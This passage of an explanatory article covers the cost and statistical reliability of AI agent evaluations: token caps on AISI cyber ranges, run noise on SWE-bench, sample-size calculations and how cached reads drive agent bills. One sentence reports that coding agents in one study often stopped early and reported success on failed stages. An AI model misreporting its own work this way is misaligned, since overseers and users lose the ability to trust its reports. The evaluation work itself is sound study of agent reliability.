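The agent is the same in every row, but the mean cost per run varies fivefold and the success rate goes from zero to 30%. Cost per success falls and then rises as the cap rises. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 study with the security company Irregular, found the same pattern in real data on difficult tasks. Few runs have time to succeed under a low cap, while most of the extra money under a high cap goes to runs that have already made a fatal mistake. AISI recommends calculating cost per success at several caps and finding the lowest.

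A cap also hides variation in cost. Opus 4.6 never finished The Last Ones, so its runs presumably all continued to the cap and therefore cost roughly the same.

Overlooking the cap can reverse a conclusion. Bowley argued that a human expert would be cheaper than Mythos Preview. The post put a Mythos run at about $880, on the grounds that the model cost five times as much per token and probably needed more tokens for the harder steps. With 3 successes in 10, that came to between $2,900 and $3,500 per success, against $1,750 to $2,625 for the human. But AISI limited Mythos Preview to 100 million tokens as well. Five times $80 is $400, so unless its mix of tokens was unusually expensive, a success cost about $1,300, which is less than the human. At the newer checkpoint's 6 in 10, it would be about $670. (Bowley also assumes that the human always succeeds, which is untested.)

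Runs with the same token limit can differ widely in price. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI's July comparison put a 100-million-token run at $85 for Opus 4.5, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. The last two are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, so it would be clearly ahead if progress were plotted against dollars instead of tokens. DeepSeek V4-Pro made less progress than Sonnet 4.5, but the price of one Opus 4.5 run would pay for 71 DeepSeek runs, which is a bargain only if some of them reach the end. On shorter tasks that DeepSeek V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 both always solved, DeepSeek cost $0.28 per task and Opus cost $12.50.

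To judge whether a cap is too low, testers can check whether the curve is still rising when it ends. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measure this by comparing the average score *y* at the cap with the score at half the cap:

growth at the cap = [y(cap) − y(cap/2)] ÷ log₁₀ 2.

Dividing the gain from one doubling of tokens by log₁₀ 2, about 0.3, converts it into percentage points per tenfold increase. A gain below 1 point counts as a plateau. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The other two had levelled off, Sonnet 4.5 at a low score and the newer Mythos checkpoint at a high one.

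This test is very sensitive because it uses five runs of a single task. If one run completes one extra step between 50 and 100 million tokens, growth is about 2 points and the curve no longer counts as flat. A plateau here therefore means that no run completed another step in the second half of its budget. With only five runs, though, it remains possible that a sixth would have made late progress.

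### Larger budgets on other tasks

The study with Irregular also tested shorter cyber tasks, with a limit of 50 million tokens per run. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The mean cost was around $10 per run and the maximum was below $60, probably because many runs succeeded early and stopped. Irregular limited its runs to 1,000 turns, and its average costs ranged from under $1 on easy tasks to nearly $100 on a few hard ones.

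Each run costs only $10, but repeated runs make testing expensive. Five runs of each of 70 tasks would cost $3,500 per model.

McFadyen and colleagues extended the comparison to other fields. They gave six models far more tokens than each benchmark's usual limit, with ten runs per task:

| Benchmark | Usual limit, in tokens | Raised limit | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
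| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gain on TerminalBench was small partly because its usual limit was already high, so the budget increased only a little. HealthBench is the clearest case where more tokens don't help, since a budget about 600 times as large added almost nothing. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

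Some of the gains also depend on feedback that a customer may not have. In half of the runs, the harness reported whether each answer was correct and let the agent try again. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. Even without feedback, a run counted as successful if any of its answers was right, so a user who sees only the final answer should expect a lower success rate.

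Low token limits reduce performance most on long tasks, because an agent generally needs more tokens for work that would take a person longer. AISI estimates that with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the best models succeed 80% of the time on cyber tasks that would take a person roughly 2 hours. With a limit of 50 million, they succeed at the same rate on tasks that would take 14 hours.

### A harder network, solved every time

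AISI has since built harder networks. On December 1, 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had succeeded in every completed run on its hardest network, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped its twelfth (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests*, 2026).

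It is fair to exclude a run that failed for outside reasons, but slower agents are more likely to encounter such faults. A customer still has to pay for a run that fails after 30 hours.

Twelve successes out of twelve don't prove perfect reliability. An agent with a true success rate of 80% would succeed twelve times in a row about 7% of the time, and the 95% confidence interval for the success rate extends down to 74%. The success counts don't distinguish the two Astra models, but their costs differ. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that the median GPT-6.2 Astra run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours, while the median GPT-6 Astra run cost $429 and took 42.6 hours.

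The "five hours" in Constantin's headline refers to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run. That run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The median run took nearly three times as long and cost more than three times as much.

All of these figures probably overstate how well the agents would do in real attacks. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a configuration error gave the agents a better starting position than AISI intended.

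## Sixty thousand repeated coding runs: how far a single score can be trusted

Coding benchmarks usually run an agent once on each of hundreds of tasks and publish the share solved. Bjarnason and colleagues checked whether that many tasks make the score steady, using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems from GitHub. They tested three models in two harnesses at two temperatures, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on all 500 tasks. This took 60,000 runs, 1.88 million tool calls and 25.6 billion tokens.

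Qwen3-32B is a medium-sized general model. DeepSWE-preview is a version of it with extra training for coding, and Devstral-2 is a larger coding model from the French company Mistral. DeepSWE-preview got its coding training in the R2E-Gym harness. The researchers wrote the other harness, nano-agent, themselves, so no model could have trained in it.

| Model and harness | Usual temperature: mean | SD | Range | Temperature 0: mean | SD | Range |
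|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4% | 0.7 | 2.2 | 16.4% | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9% | 1.4 | 5.0 | 22.3% | 1.8 | 5.4 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4% | 1.0 | 3.6 | 20.4% | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 1.5 | 5.4 | 19.2% | 1.5 | 4.6 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5% | 1.1 | 3.2 | 63.8% | 1.6 | 6.0 |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9% | 1.5 | 4.8 | 35.4% | 1.7 | 5.8 |

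The standard deviations (SD) and ranges are in percentage points and describe whole passes. The best pass beat the worst by 2.2 to 6.0 points. At temperature 0, Devstral-2 in nano-agent scored 60.6% on its worst pass and 66.6% on its best, so anyone who ran only one pass could have reported either score.

Temperature 0 didn't make the scores steadier. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points in three of the six rows. It rose in four rows and stayed the same in two, though ten passes are too few to show that any one of the increases is real. Temperature 0 also cut DeepSWE-preview's score by more than 10 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, partly because doing so changes the behaviour under test.

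Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, recommends estimating the standard deviation from how often each task flips between success and failure, because this uses far more of the data than comparing a few total scores. The two methods gave different results for *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024), in which GPT-4 attempted a similar set of 300 tasks six times. The six scores had a standard deviation of only 0.49 points. But GPT-4 solved 17.9% of tasks in one run and 23.9% in at least one of two, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If the runs were independent, six scores would be this close together only about one time in fifty.

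### Where repeated runs diverge

Bjarnason and colleagues also looked for the first token at which two runs of the same task differed. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median position was token 5 at the usual temperature and token 56 at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B, it was token 9 at the usual temperature and token 32 at temperature 0. The median split came within the first 1% of a run's text.

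In one task, the agent had to add a method to a class in Django, a web framework. Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 produced the same 93 tokens of reasoning. At token 94, one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run then searched a single file, inserted the method in the wrong place and broke the program. The second searched a whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task.

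Most early splits don't change the result, since a standard deviation of 1.5 points means that two runs of the same task have different outcomes only a little over a fifth of the time. When outcomes do differ, the gap can be large. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, one model's score on a single task ranged from 0 to 0.679 out of 1, even though the software started in the same state each time.

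### How many passes a comparison needs

Statistical power is the chance that an experiment will detect a difference that really exists. If two agents' scores both have standard deviation σ and their true scores differ by Δ, the number of passes each agent needs is

n = 2 × [(z₁ + z₂) × σ ÷ Δ]².

Here z₁ is 1.96 for the usual 5% significance level and z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power. Bjarnason and colleagues worked out n for the smallest, median and largest standard deviations in their data:

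| True difference | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 passes | 36 passes | 51 passes |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Nine passes with each of two agents come to 9,000 runs, which is enough to detect a two-point difference. Detecting a one-point difference takes 36,000 runs, because halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed.

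The researchers recommend making several passes, choosing the number by a power calculation, and reporting pass@k and pass^k alongside the average. Their claim that ten passes can reliably detect differences of 2 points holds at the median standard deviation but not at the largest. The table's entries of one or two passes need some care, because the formula assumes that the tester already knows σ, which can't be estimated from a single pass.

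The three models are much weaker than today's leading models, so these run counts may not apply to the newer ones. A task that an agent always solves adds no noise to the score, so a model that solves nearly everything should have steadier scores.

### Run noise and task-sampling error

Suppose an agent always solves 275 of the 500 tasks, never solves 75, and has a 50% chance of solving each of the other 150. Its expected score is 70%. Only the results on those 150 tasks vary between passes, and each has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The number of tasks solved therefore has a variance of 37.5 and a standard deviation of about 6 tasks, or 1.2 percentage points. This variation is run noise, and averaging over more passes reduces it.

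The choice of tasks is a second source of error, because another 500 GitHub problems might have been easier or harder. If we treat the 500 as a random sample of all such problems, the standard error of a 70% score from one pass is √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 500), or about 2.0 points. This total already includes the run noise. Miller separates the two parts:

variance of the score = (B + W ÷ K) ÷ N,

where N is the number of tasks and K the number of passes. B is the variance between tasks, meaning how much their success rates differ, and W is the average variance within a task, meaning how much repeated runs of it differ. In the example B is 0.135 and W is 0.075. The standard error is 2.0 points with one pass, 1.7 with five, and still 1.6 with an unlimited number.

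The right error bar depends on the claim. An error bar that covers only run noise is enough to claim that one agent scores higher on SWE-bench Verified, or for a company that tests agents on exactly the jobs it wants done. A claim that an agent is better at fixing software in general needs the larger error bar. The run counts in the previous table allow only for run noise, so nine passes can show that one agent is better on these 500 tasks, but not that it would also be better on a different 500.

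With five passes over the 500 problems, the standard error is about 1.7 points for software problems in general and 0.5 for these 500. Pooling all 2,500 runs as if they were independent gives √(0.21 ÷ 2,500), or 0.9 points, which is wrong for both. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, found the same problem in real data. They ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming puzzles, and pooling typically made the error bars half the correct width for new puzzles and twice the correct width for the same puzzles. With correct error bars, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs in the ranking were too close to separate.

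### Comparing two agents task by task

Two agents tend to find the same tasks easy and the same tasks hard. A paired comparison takes advantage of this by looking at the difference on each task. In an invented example with one pass each, agent A solves 350 of the 500 tasks and agent B solves 325:

| | B solves it | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A solves it | 284 | 66 |
| A fails | 41 | 109 |

Someone who saw only the two totals would calculate a standard error of about 3.0 points for the 5-point gap. The gap is then 1.7 standard errors, and two equally good agents would produce one that large about one time in eleven. With the full table, the 393 tasks on which the agents agree cancel out. A won 66 of the other 107 and B won 41. The standard error falls to about 2.1 points, making the gap 2.4 standard errors, which two equally good agents would produce about one time in 65. The extra precision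 requires no more runs, but it does require testers to publish results for each task.

Wang compared many pairs of models and found that, as a rule of thumb, the paired standard error of the difference between two models' scores is about the same as the standard error of one model's score when each task is run once. For a 70% score on 500 tasks, that is 2.0 points, close to the figure in the example.

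Repetition helps more when the comparison is paired. Pairing removes much of the variation between tasks, so most of the remaining variation is run noise, which extra passes reduce. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short coding problems, Wang estimates that a difference must reach 11 points to be significant without pairing or repetition, 8 points with either one, and 2 to 4 points with both.

Repeating the same tasks helps only up to a point. Suppose two agents resemble the 70% agent above, and their success rates across tasks have a correlation of 0.8. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between them on software problems in general, the true difference must be about 5.7 points with one pass of the 500 tasks, 3.6 with five passes and 2.9 with unlimited passes. Reliably detecting a difference smaller than 2.9 points requires more tasks.

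### Intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the total variance that lies between tasks:

ICC = B ÷ (B + W).

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is 1 if each task has the same outcome on every run, and 0 if all tasks are equally likely to succeed. The agent with the 70% success rate has an ICC of 0.135 ÷ 0.21, or 0.64.

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured the ICC on GAIA, a set of research and reasoning questions at three levels of difficulty. They ran GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search, 64 times on each question. The disagreement columns below are calculated from their variances and give the chance that two runs of the same question have different outcomes.

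| GAIA level | GPT-4o: accuracy | ICC | Disagreement | GPT-5: accuracy | ICC | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (53 questions) | 23% | 0.56 | 16% | 62% | 0.77 | 11% |
| 2 (86 questions) | 23% | 0.66 | 12% | 54% | 0.75 | 13% |
| 3 (26 questions) | 7% | 0.30 | 9% | 44% | 0.63 | 19% |

The ICC is useful for deciding how many times to repeat a test, but it is a poor way to compare the consistency of agents with very different scores. Mustahsan and colleagues treat a higher ICC as a sign of a more consistent agent and conclude that GPT-5 is much more consistent than GPT-4o at level 3. At that level, however, two GPT-5 runs disagreed about twice as often as two GPT-4o runs. GPT-4o's ICC was low mainly because the model failed nearly every question, which left little variation between questions.

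On FRAMES, which requires agents to combine facts from several documents, the researchers tested eight configurations on 50 questions. GPT-5 with search had the highest accuracy, 77%, and the lowest ICC, 0.50. GPT-4o with search had an accuracy of 64% and the highest ICC, 0.74. The disagreement rates here also show GPT-5 as less consistent, at 18% compared with 13% for GPT-4o.

According to Mustahsan and colleagues, the ICC settles after 8 to 16 runs per question on the easier GAIA levels and takes at least 32 on the hardest. For GPT-4o at level 3, it fell from 0.43 with two runs to 0.30 with 64. Much of this change seems to come from their formula, which estimates B from the spread of each question's average score. With only a few runs, those averages also contain run noise. Allowing for that noise reproduces the two-run figures to within about 0.01 in five of the six cases in the table.

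Zhou and colleagues subtract the run noise before calculating B. From two or three runs of each puzzle in half of their set, they could predict the ICC on the other half to within about 0.1 on average. Their models wrote each program in a single reply, so agents may need more runs. Two or three per task still looks like a reasonable start if there are plenty of tasks.

### Many tasks once or a few tasks often

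With a fixed number of runs, spreading them over more tasks gives a more precise estimate of general ability. For the 70% agent and 400 runs:

| Tasks | Runs per task | Standard error for tasks in general |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 2.3 points |
| 100 | 4 | 3.9 points |
| 10 | 40 | 11.7 points |

Running every task once has a drawback, since it can't show which tasks an agent solves reliably. Good tasks are also expensive to write and check. Zhou and colleagues calculate the most economical number of runs per task as

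K = √[(W ÷ B) × (cost of a new task ÷ cost of a run)].

For the 70% agent, K is about 7 if a task costs 100 times as much as a run, and between 2 and 3 if it costs ten times as much. A long cyber attack run with Opus 4.5 costs $85, so a task would have to cost $8,500 to justify seven runs.

A recent test took the few-tasks approach. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) reports 640 runs on ten tasks from companies' private code, such as making a billing service charge the right tax. Eight configurations, using six different harnesses, attempted every task eight times:

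| Model | Runs solved, out of 80 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 31 | 38.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27 | 33.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 25 | 31.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 23 | 28.8% |
| Grok 4.6 | 19 | 23.8% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 19 | 23.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 15 | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13 | 16.2% |

Private code is an advantage because the models can't have seen the solutions on the public internet, but ten tasks are very few. If these agents have the same ICC as the 70% agent, Fable's lead over Astra is only about 1.1 standard errors, even when judged on these ten tasks alone. If their success rates also have a correlation of 0.8, a gap would have to be about 20 points to be significant for company code in general. Only Fable's leads over the bottom two models, Kimi K3 (20 points) and GPT-5.6 Sol (22.5 points), are that large.

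In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026), which ran each of 100 tasks five times, the two leaders on Real-SWE finished in the opposite order, with Astra at 63.7% and Fable 5.1 at 46.5%. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 67.3%, but its lead over Astra wasn't significant. Pigott ran every model in the same harness and gave partial credit, so luck may not be the only reason for the reversal. Still, it would be a mistake to choose Fable over Astra because of four extra successes in 80 on Real-SWE.

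### Server resources and faulty tasks

Some errors affect every run in the same direction, and repetition can't remove them. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, published in 2026, measured the effect of the computers agents work on. The company tested one Claude model in one harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, and varied only the computing resources, across six settings. The strictest setting stopped a task as soon as it exceeded its recommended allowance, and the loosest had no limit.

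The loosest resource setting raised the score by 6 points. Up to three times the recommended resources, the increase mostly prevented crashes, and the score didn't change significantly. Beyond that, the agent could solve tasks in new ways, such as by installing large software packages that it previously didn't have enough memory to install. On SWE-bench, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.5 points. Anthropic recommends being sceptical of leads of less than 3 points unless the testers have documented and matched their setups. Terminal-Bench has since used Anthropic's method to set the resources for version 4.0, which also allows eight hours for every task.

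The tasks can also be faulty. *Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, reports defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, including instructions that were too specific and checks that were too loose. Fixing them raised agents' scores by up to 12 points, twice the largest range in the 60,000-run study. The ranking of the 19 agents hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.96 between the old and new orders.

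## Eight models on the same 500 coding tasks: where the money goes

Bai and colleagues used the same 500 GitHub problems as the 60,000-run study but tracked spending as well as scores. They ran each of eight models four times on every problem, for a total of 16,000 runs, all in a harness called OpenHands. The models were Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5, GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and two open-weight Chinese models, Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-Coder.

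Their paper gives two different figures for how much the cost of a task varies. According to the abstract, runs of the same task can differ by up to 30 times in tokens, while a chart shows the most expensive of four runs at about twice the cheapest. The factor of two is an average, and the factor of 30 is the extreme among 4,000 groups of four runs (eight models on 500 tasks). A single run that keeps repeating the same steps or quits after a few is enough to produce such a ratio, though the researchers don't describe the runs behind it. The factor of two is the better guide for an ordinary task, but the factor of 30 is a good reason to set a spending cap.

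### Why later steps cost more

Rereading the whole conversation at every step adds up quickly. Suppose each step adds 2,000 tokens, counting both the model's output and the tool's reply. The model then reads 2,000 tokens at the first step, 4,000 at the second, and so on. Over a run of *n* steps,

tokens read = 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + n) = 2,000 × n(n + 1) ÷ 2.

An agent reads about 2.6 million tokens in a 50-step run and about 10.1 million in a 100-step run, so doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the number of tokens read.

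The bill grows more slowly than that because new text costs full price only once. The table applies Claude Sonnet 4.5's prices to the same example, assuming 300 of each step's 2,000 tokens are output. Per million tokens, cached reads cost $0.30, cache writes $3.75 and output $15.

| Steps | Tokens read | Cached reads | Cache writes and output | Total | Cached reads as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
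| 25 | 650,000 | $0.18 | $0.30 | $0.48 | 38% |
| 50 | 2,550,000 | $0.74 | $0.60 | $1.34 | 55% |
| 100 | 10,100,000 | $2.97 | $1.20 | $4.17 | 71% |

The second 50 steps cost more than twice as much as the first 50.

Costs rise less steeply in real runs. *TurnCost* (Kumar, 2026) recalculated the bills for 600 published coding runs by two open-weight models in two harnesses. Cost grew in proportion to the number of steps raised to the power 1.23, so doubling the steps multiplied the cost by about 2.3. From the shortest tenth of runs to the longest tenth, the median number of steps rose from 36 to 168 and the median cost rose sevenfold. The formula above would give a 21-fold increase in reading. The gap is partly because the longer runs had smaller tool replies, with a median of 334 tokens against 655.

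The number of steps alone accounted for 84% of the variation in cost (on a logarithmic scale), while the average size of the tool replies accounted for only 4%. Kumar acknowledges that some of that 84% is automatic, because a run's cost is the sum of the costs of its steps. The published collection left out runs that hit their step limit, so the longest and most expensive runs are missing.

This growth also helps explain why identical requests cost such different amounts. In *An Empirical Cost Attribution of Context-Compression Gateways in Multi-Turn Coding Agents* (2026), the same configuration took from 7 to 18 steps on the same task. By the formula, the longest run would read about six times as many tokens as the shortest.

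### How cheap cached reads come to dominate the bill

Bai and colleagues broke down the cost of Sonnet 4.5's runs by type of token and by phase of work: setting up, exploring the code, fixing it, validating the fix and closing out. Cached reads accounted for the most tokens and the most dollars in every phase.

An output token from Sonnet 4.5 costs 50 times as much as a cached input token. (The paper gives a ratio of roughly 80, which matches GPT-5's prices.) Cached reads therefore cost more in total than output whenever the model reads more than 50 cached tokens for each token it writes, which it usually does over a long run.

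The researchers also tracked one 31-step run. The cost of cached reads rose slowly and steadily, while spikes in cost came from steps that added something new, such as opening a file, running tests or writing a script. Each addition keeps costing money because the agent rereads it at every later step. If an agent opens a 2,000-token file at step 10 of a 100-step run, storing the file costs about three-quarters of a cent, and rereading it over the remaining 90 steps costs 5.4 cents in total.

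Other records of agent use show the same pattern. In *expensively quadratic*, a blog post by the coding-agent maker exe.dev, cached reads made up half the cost of one conversation by 27,500 tokens and 87% of its final cost of $12.93. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026) analyses ten weeks of one engineer's work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which read about 260 cached tokens for every token it wrote. At Anthropic's usual price ratios, cached reads would make up about half of that engineer's bill, and storing text in the cache would account for most of the rest.

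The engineer's records also show that earlier tasks make later ones in the same session more expensive. The average cached text per step grew from 70,000 tokens in the first tenth of a session to 372,000 in the last, but only 1.4-fold within a single task. Most of what the agent reread late in a session therefore came from earlier tasks, and starting a new conversation for each task would avoid that cost.

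In short tasks, hidden reasoning can be the main expense, rather than cached reads. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Smékal (2026) ran Kimi K3 2,700 times on five of the SWE-bench Verified tasks. Output was 2.7% of the tokens but 51% of the cost, while cached reads were about 36% of the cost. An output token again cost about 50 times as much as a cached one, but the runs were fairly short, with medians of 12 to 38 steps, and the model read only about 35 cached tokens for each token it wrote.

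The discount also depends on the harness leaving the earlier part of the conversation unchanged. According to *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026), the reusable share falls to 1% or lower in applications that rearrange the text at every step. In *Continuous Process-Level Evaluation for Evolving Enterprise AI Agent Skills* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 cost an average of $1.54 per run in a harness with 92.7% caching and $9.11 in one with none, although the two harnesses may have differed in other ways.

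### Why some models used more tokens

Kimi-K2 and Sonnet 4.5 each used over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5. At Sonnet's prices, 1.5 million tokens cost $0.45 as cached reads and $4.50 as fresh input, so the extra tokens add at least $225 over one run of the 500 tasks. Spending more didn't guarantee higher accuracy. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 combined high accuracy with low cost, while Kimi-K2 had the highest token use and the lowest accuracy of the eight.

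Bai and colleagues looked separately at the 230 tasks that every model solved and the 100 that none did. The models ranked in the same order by token use on both sets, so the gap between them doesn't come only from some models continuing to work on hard problems that others abandon. The gap was wider on the unsolved tasks, however. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 used less than half a million more tokens on those than on the solved ones, while Kimi-K2 used about 2 million more. All these results come from a single harness, and the models might compare differently in another.

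The models that used fewer tokens opened and edited files less often. For Qwen3-Coder, Sonnet 4 and Kimi-K2, about half of all file actions repeated an earlier action on the same file. When a model attempted the same task four times, its more expensive runs also had far more repeated viewing and editing. Opening a file again raises the cost by putting a second copy into the conversation and by adding a step at which the model rereads everything else. Some of this repetition is probably sensible, since an agent often has good reason to look again at a file it has just changed.

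Agents also tend to keep working after they have solved the problem. *Termination Lag* (2026) tested five models on three coding benchmarks and found that a median of 35% to 60% of the steps in a successful run came after the first correct version of the code. Later steps involve more reading, so their share of tokens is even higher. In the 2,000-token example, the last 35% of steps account for about 58% of the reading, and the last 60% for about 84%. Only part of this is waste, because an agent has to check its code before it can know the code is correct. Sometimes, though, a later edit broke the fix.

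### Expensive runs of the same task

Tasks that used more tokens had lower success rates, which is unsurprising because hard tasks take longer. To control for difficulty, Bai and colleagues compared four runs of the same task by the same model, ranked from cheapest to most expensive. On average, success rose modestly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest, then levelled off across the two most expensive.

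*Multi-step SWE* (2026) found something similar when agents repeatedly extended their own code. When the same model both passed and failed the same stage of a project, its passing and failing sessions lasted about equally long (median ratio 1.05). Only 12% of failed stages came within five minutes of the time limit; more often, the agent stopped early and reported success.

*Continue or Restart?* (2026) explains why stopping any run that looks expensive may not save money. A monitor that watches the first 20,000 tokens may only be detecting that the task is hard, in which case screening the task before starting would have been cheaper. Stopping and restarting helps only if the new attempt is more likely than the old one to succeed within the remaining budget. Evidence that failed and successful sessions last about equally long suggests that elapsed time, at least, is a poor signal of whether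 a run will fail.

### What newer models cost

All eight models in the study now have successors, and the benchmark is nearly solved. On Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a leaderboard last updated in September, Claude Opus 5 solved 97.0% of the tasks, using an average of $1.29 and 1.09 million tokens per task. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol 96.2%. These scores are so close that price is a better reason than score to choose between the models for this kind of work.

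Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *TokenCast*, ran six models in OpenHands on 144 of the same tasks. These models came out between the ones in the original study and today's best, apart from Llama, which is older and very small:

| Model | Median tokens per run | Runs that solved the task |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 211,500 | 31.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 253,500 | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 314,500 | 36.3% |
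| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 336,800 | 33.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 470,700 | 54.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 619,700 | 11.8% |

The Claude model still used more tokens than the OpenAI one, but only by about 156,000, roughly a tenth of the gap between Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The gap may be smaller partly because the researchers used the lowest reasoning settings for the Claude, GPT and Gemini models and reported medians instead of averages. The order also changed in a second harness, where Gemini went from using the fewest tokens of the three to using the most.

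Price differences between the companies persist on harder work. For Senior SWE-Bench, a software engineering test, Snorkel AI (2026) lists output costs of $2.98 for Claude Fable 5, $1.80 for Claude Opus 5 and $0.99 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But paying more doesn't reliably buy a better result. In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026), Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 scored 81% and 77%, while Claude Fable 5.1 scored 64% and cost more than twice as much as either.

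### Forecasting the bill

Bai and colleagues asked each model to inspect a task and estimate how many tokens it would need, without attempting a fix. The highest correlation between estimated and actual use was 0.39, for Sonnet 4.5's output tokens, so even those estimates accounted for only about 15% of the variation. Every model guessed too low, especially for input tokens. This may be partly because an agent rereads its earlier steps at each new one, so an agent that expects 50 steps and takes 100 will underestimate its input by a factor of four.

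For Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, predicting what a task would cost was more than twice as expensive as doing it. For Sonnet 4.5, the prediction cost about a third as much as the task, and for GPT-5.2, less than 6% as much.

Human estimates of how long a task will take don't reliably predict how many tokens an agent will use on it. Software developers had sorted the tasks by how long a professional would need. Agents tended to use more tokens on the tasks rated longer, but about 7% of those rated under 15 minutes took more tokens than the average task rated over an hour.

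TokenCast is a statistical model, trained on records of completed runs, that updates its forecast after each step of a new run. It estimates how many steps remain and how much text the agent will reread during them. If the agent has added 40,000 tokens so far and has 30 steps left, rereading that text will use 1.2 million tokens. The forecast needs no extra calls to a language model and takes about 33 milliseconds of computing time per run.

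Across four benchmarks and six models, TokenCast's error was on average 2.2% larger than that of the best rival method before a run started, but 27.8% smaller once the run was under way. For GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Verified, its typical error fell from 144,000 tokens before the start to 80,000 during the run. Part of that fall is automatic, because less of the run remains to be predicted. The error from simply guessing the median of past runs also fell, from 179,000 to 130,000. TokenCast's error was 20% smaller than that of the simple guess before the start and 38% smaller during the run.

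Ouyang and colleagues also replayed recorded runs to test using the forecasts to decide when to stop them. This method used 21.3% fewer tokens on average than a fixed token budget, while letting the same share of runs finish. They didn't check in the replay whether those runs had solved their tasks.

Another option is to run the task once first. Smékal used the cost of a single run at low effort, about 11 cents, to predict what the same task would cost with other effort settings and other wordings of the request. The median error fell from 161% without a trial run to 36% with one, and the correlation with actual costs rose from 0.08 to 0.72. Comparing this correlation with the 0.39 above overstates the improvement, because the median cost of the five tasks ranged from 11 cents to $1.16, and knowing roughly how expensive each task is already produces a high correlation. The method also requires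 doing the task, so it is most useful for jobs that will come up again.

### Spread in proportion to cost

Smékal repeated every setting 15 times, which gives a much better measure of spread than four runs. The standard deviation in dollars rose almost in proportion to the average cost: a setting that cost ten times as much had about 12 times the standard deviation. Rewording the request changed the average cost, but the spread stayed about the same as a percentage of that average. For example, cutting a detailed specification to a bare description raised costs by about 30% without much change in the percentage spread.

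The typical spread was a factor of 1.34. If the logarithms of the costs follow a bell curve and the typical cost is $1, about two-thirds of runs will cost between 75 cents and $1.34.

With a spread of 1.34, the most expensive of four runs should cost about 1.8 times as much as the cheapest, close to the average factor of two that Bai and colleagues found with different models and a different harness. With 15 runs, the expected ratio rises to about 2.8. With that spread, a ratio of 30 among four runs would be practically impossible, even in 4,000 attempts, so the extreme cases must come from tasks or runs with a much wider spread than usual.

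If every task varied by the same percentage between runs, expensive tasks would still vary more in tokens and dollars. So the larger variation they observed on expensive tasks doesn't establish their conclusion that agents become less stable as tasks get more complex. That would require a wider *relative* spread on complex tasks.

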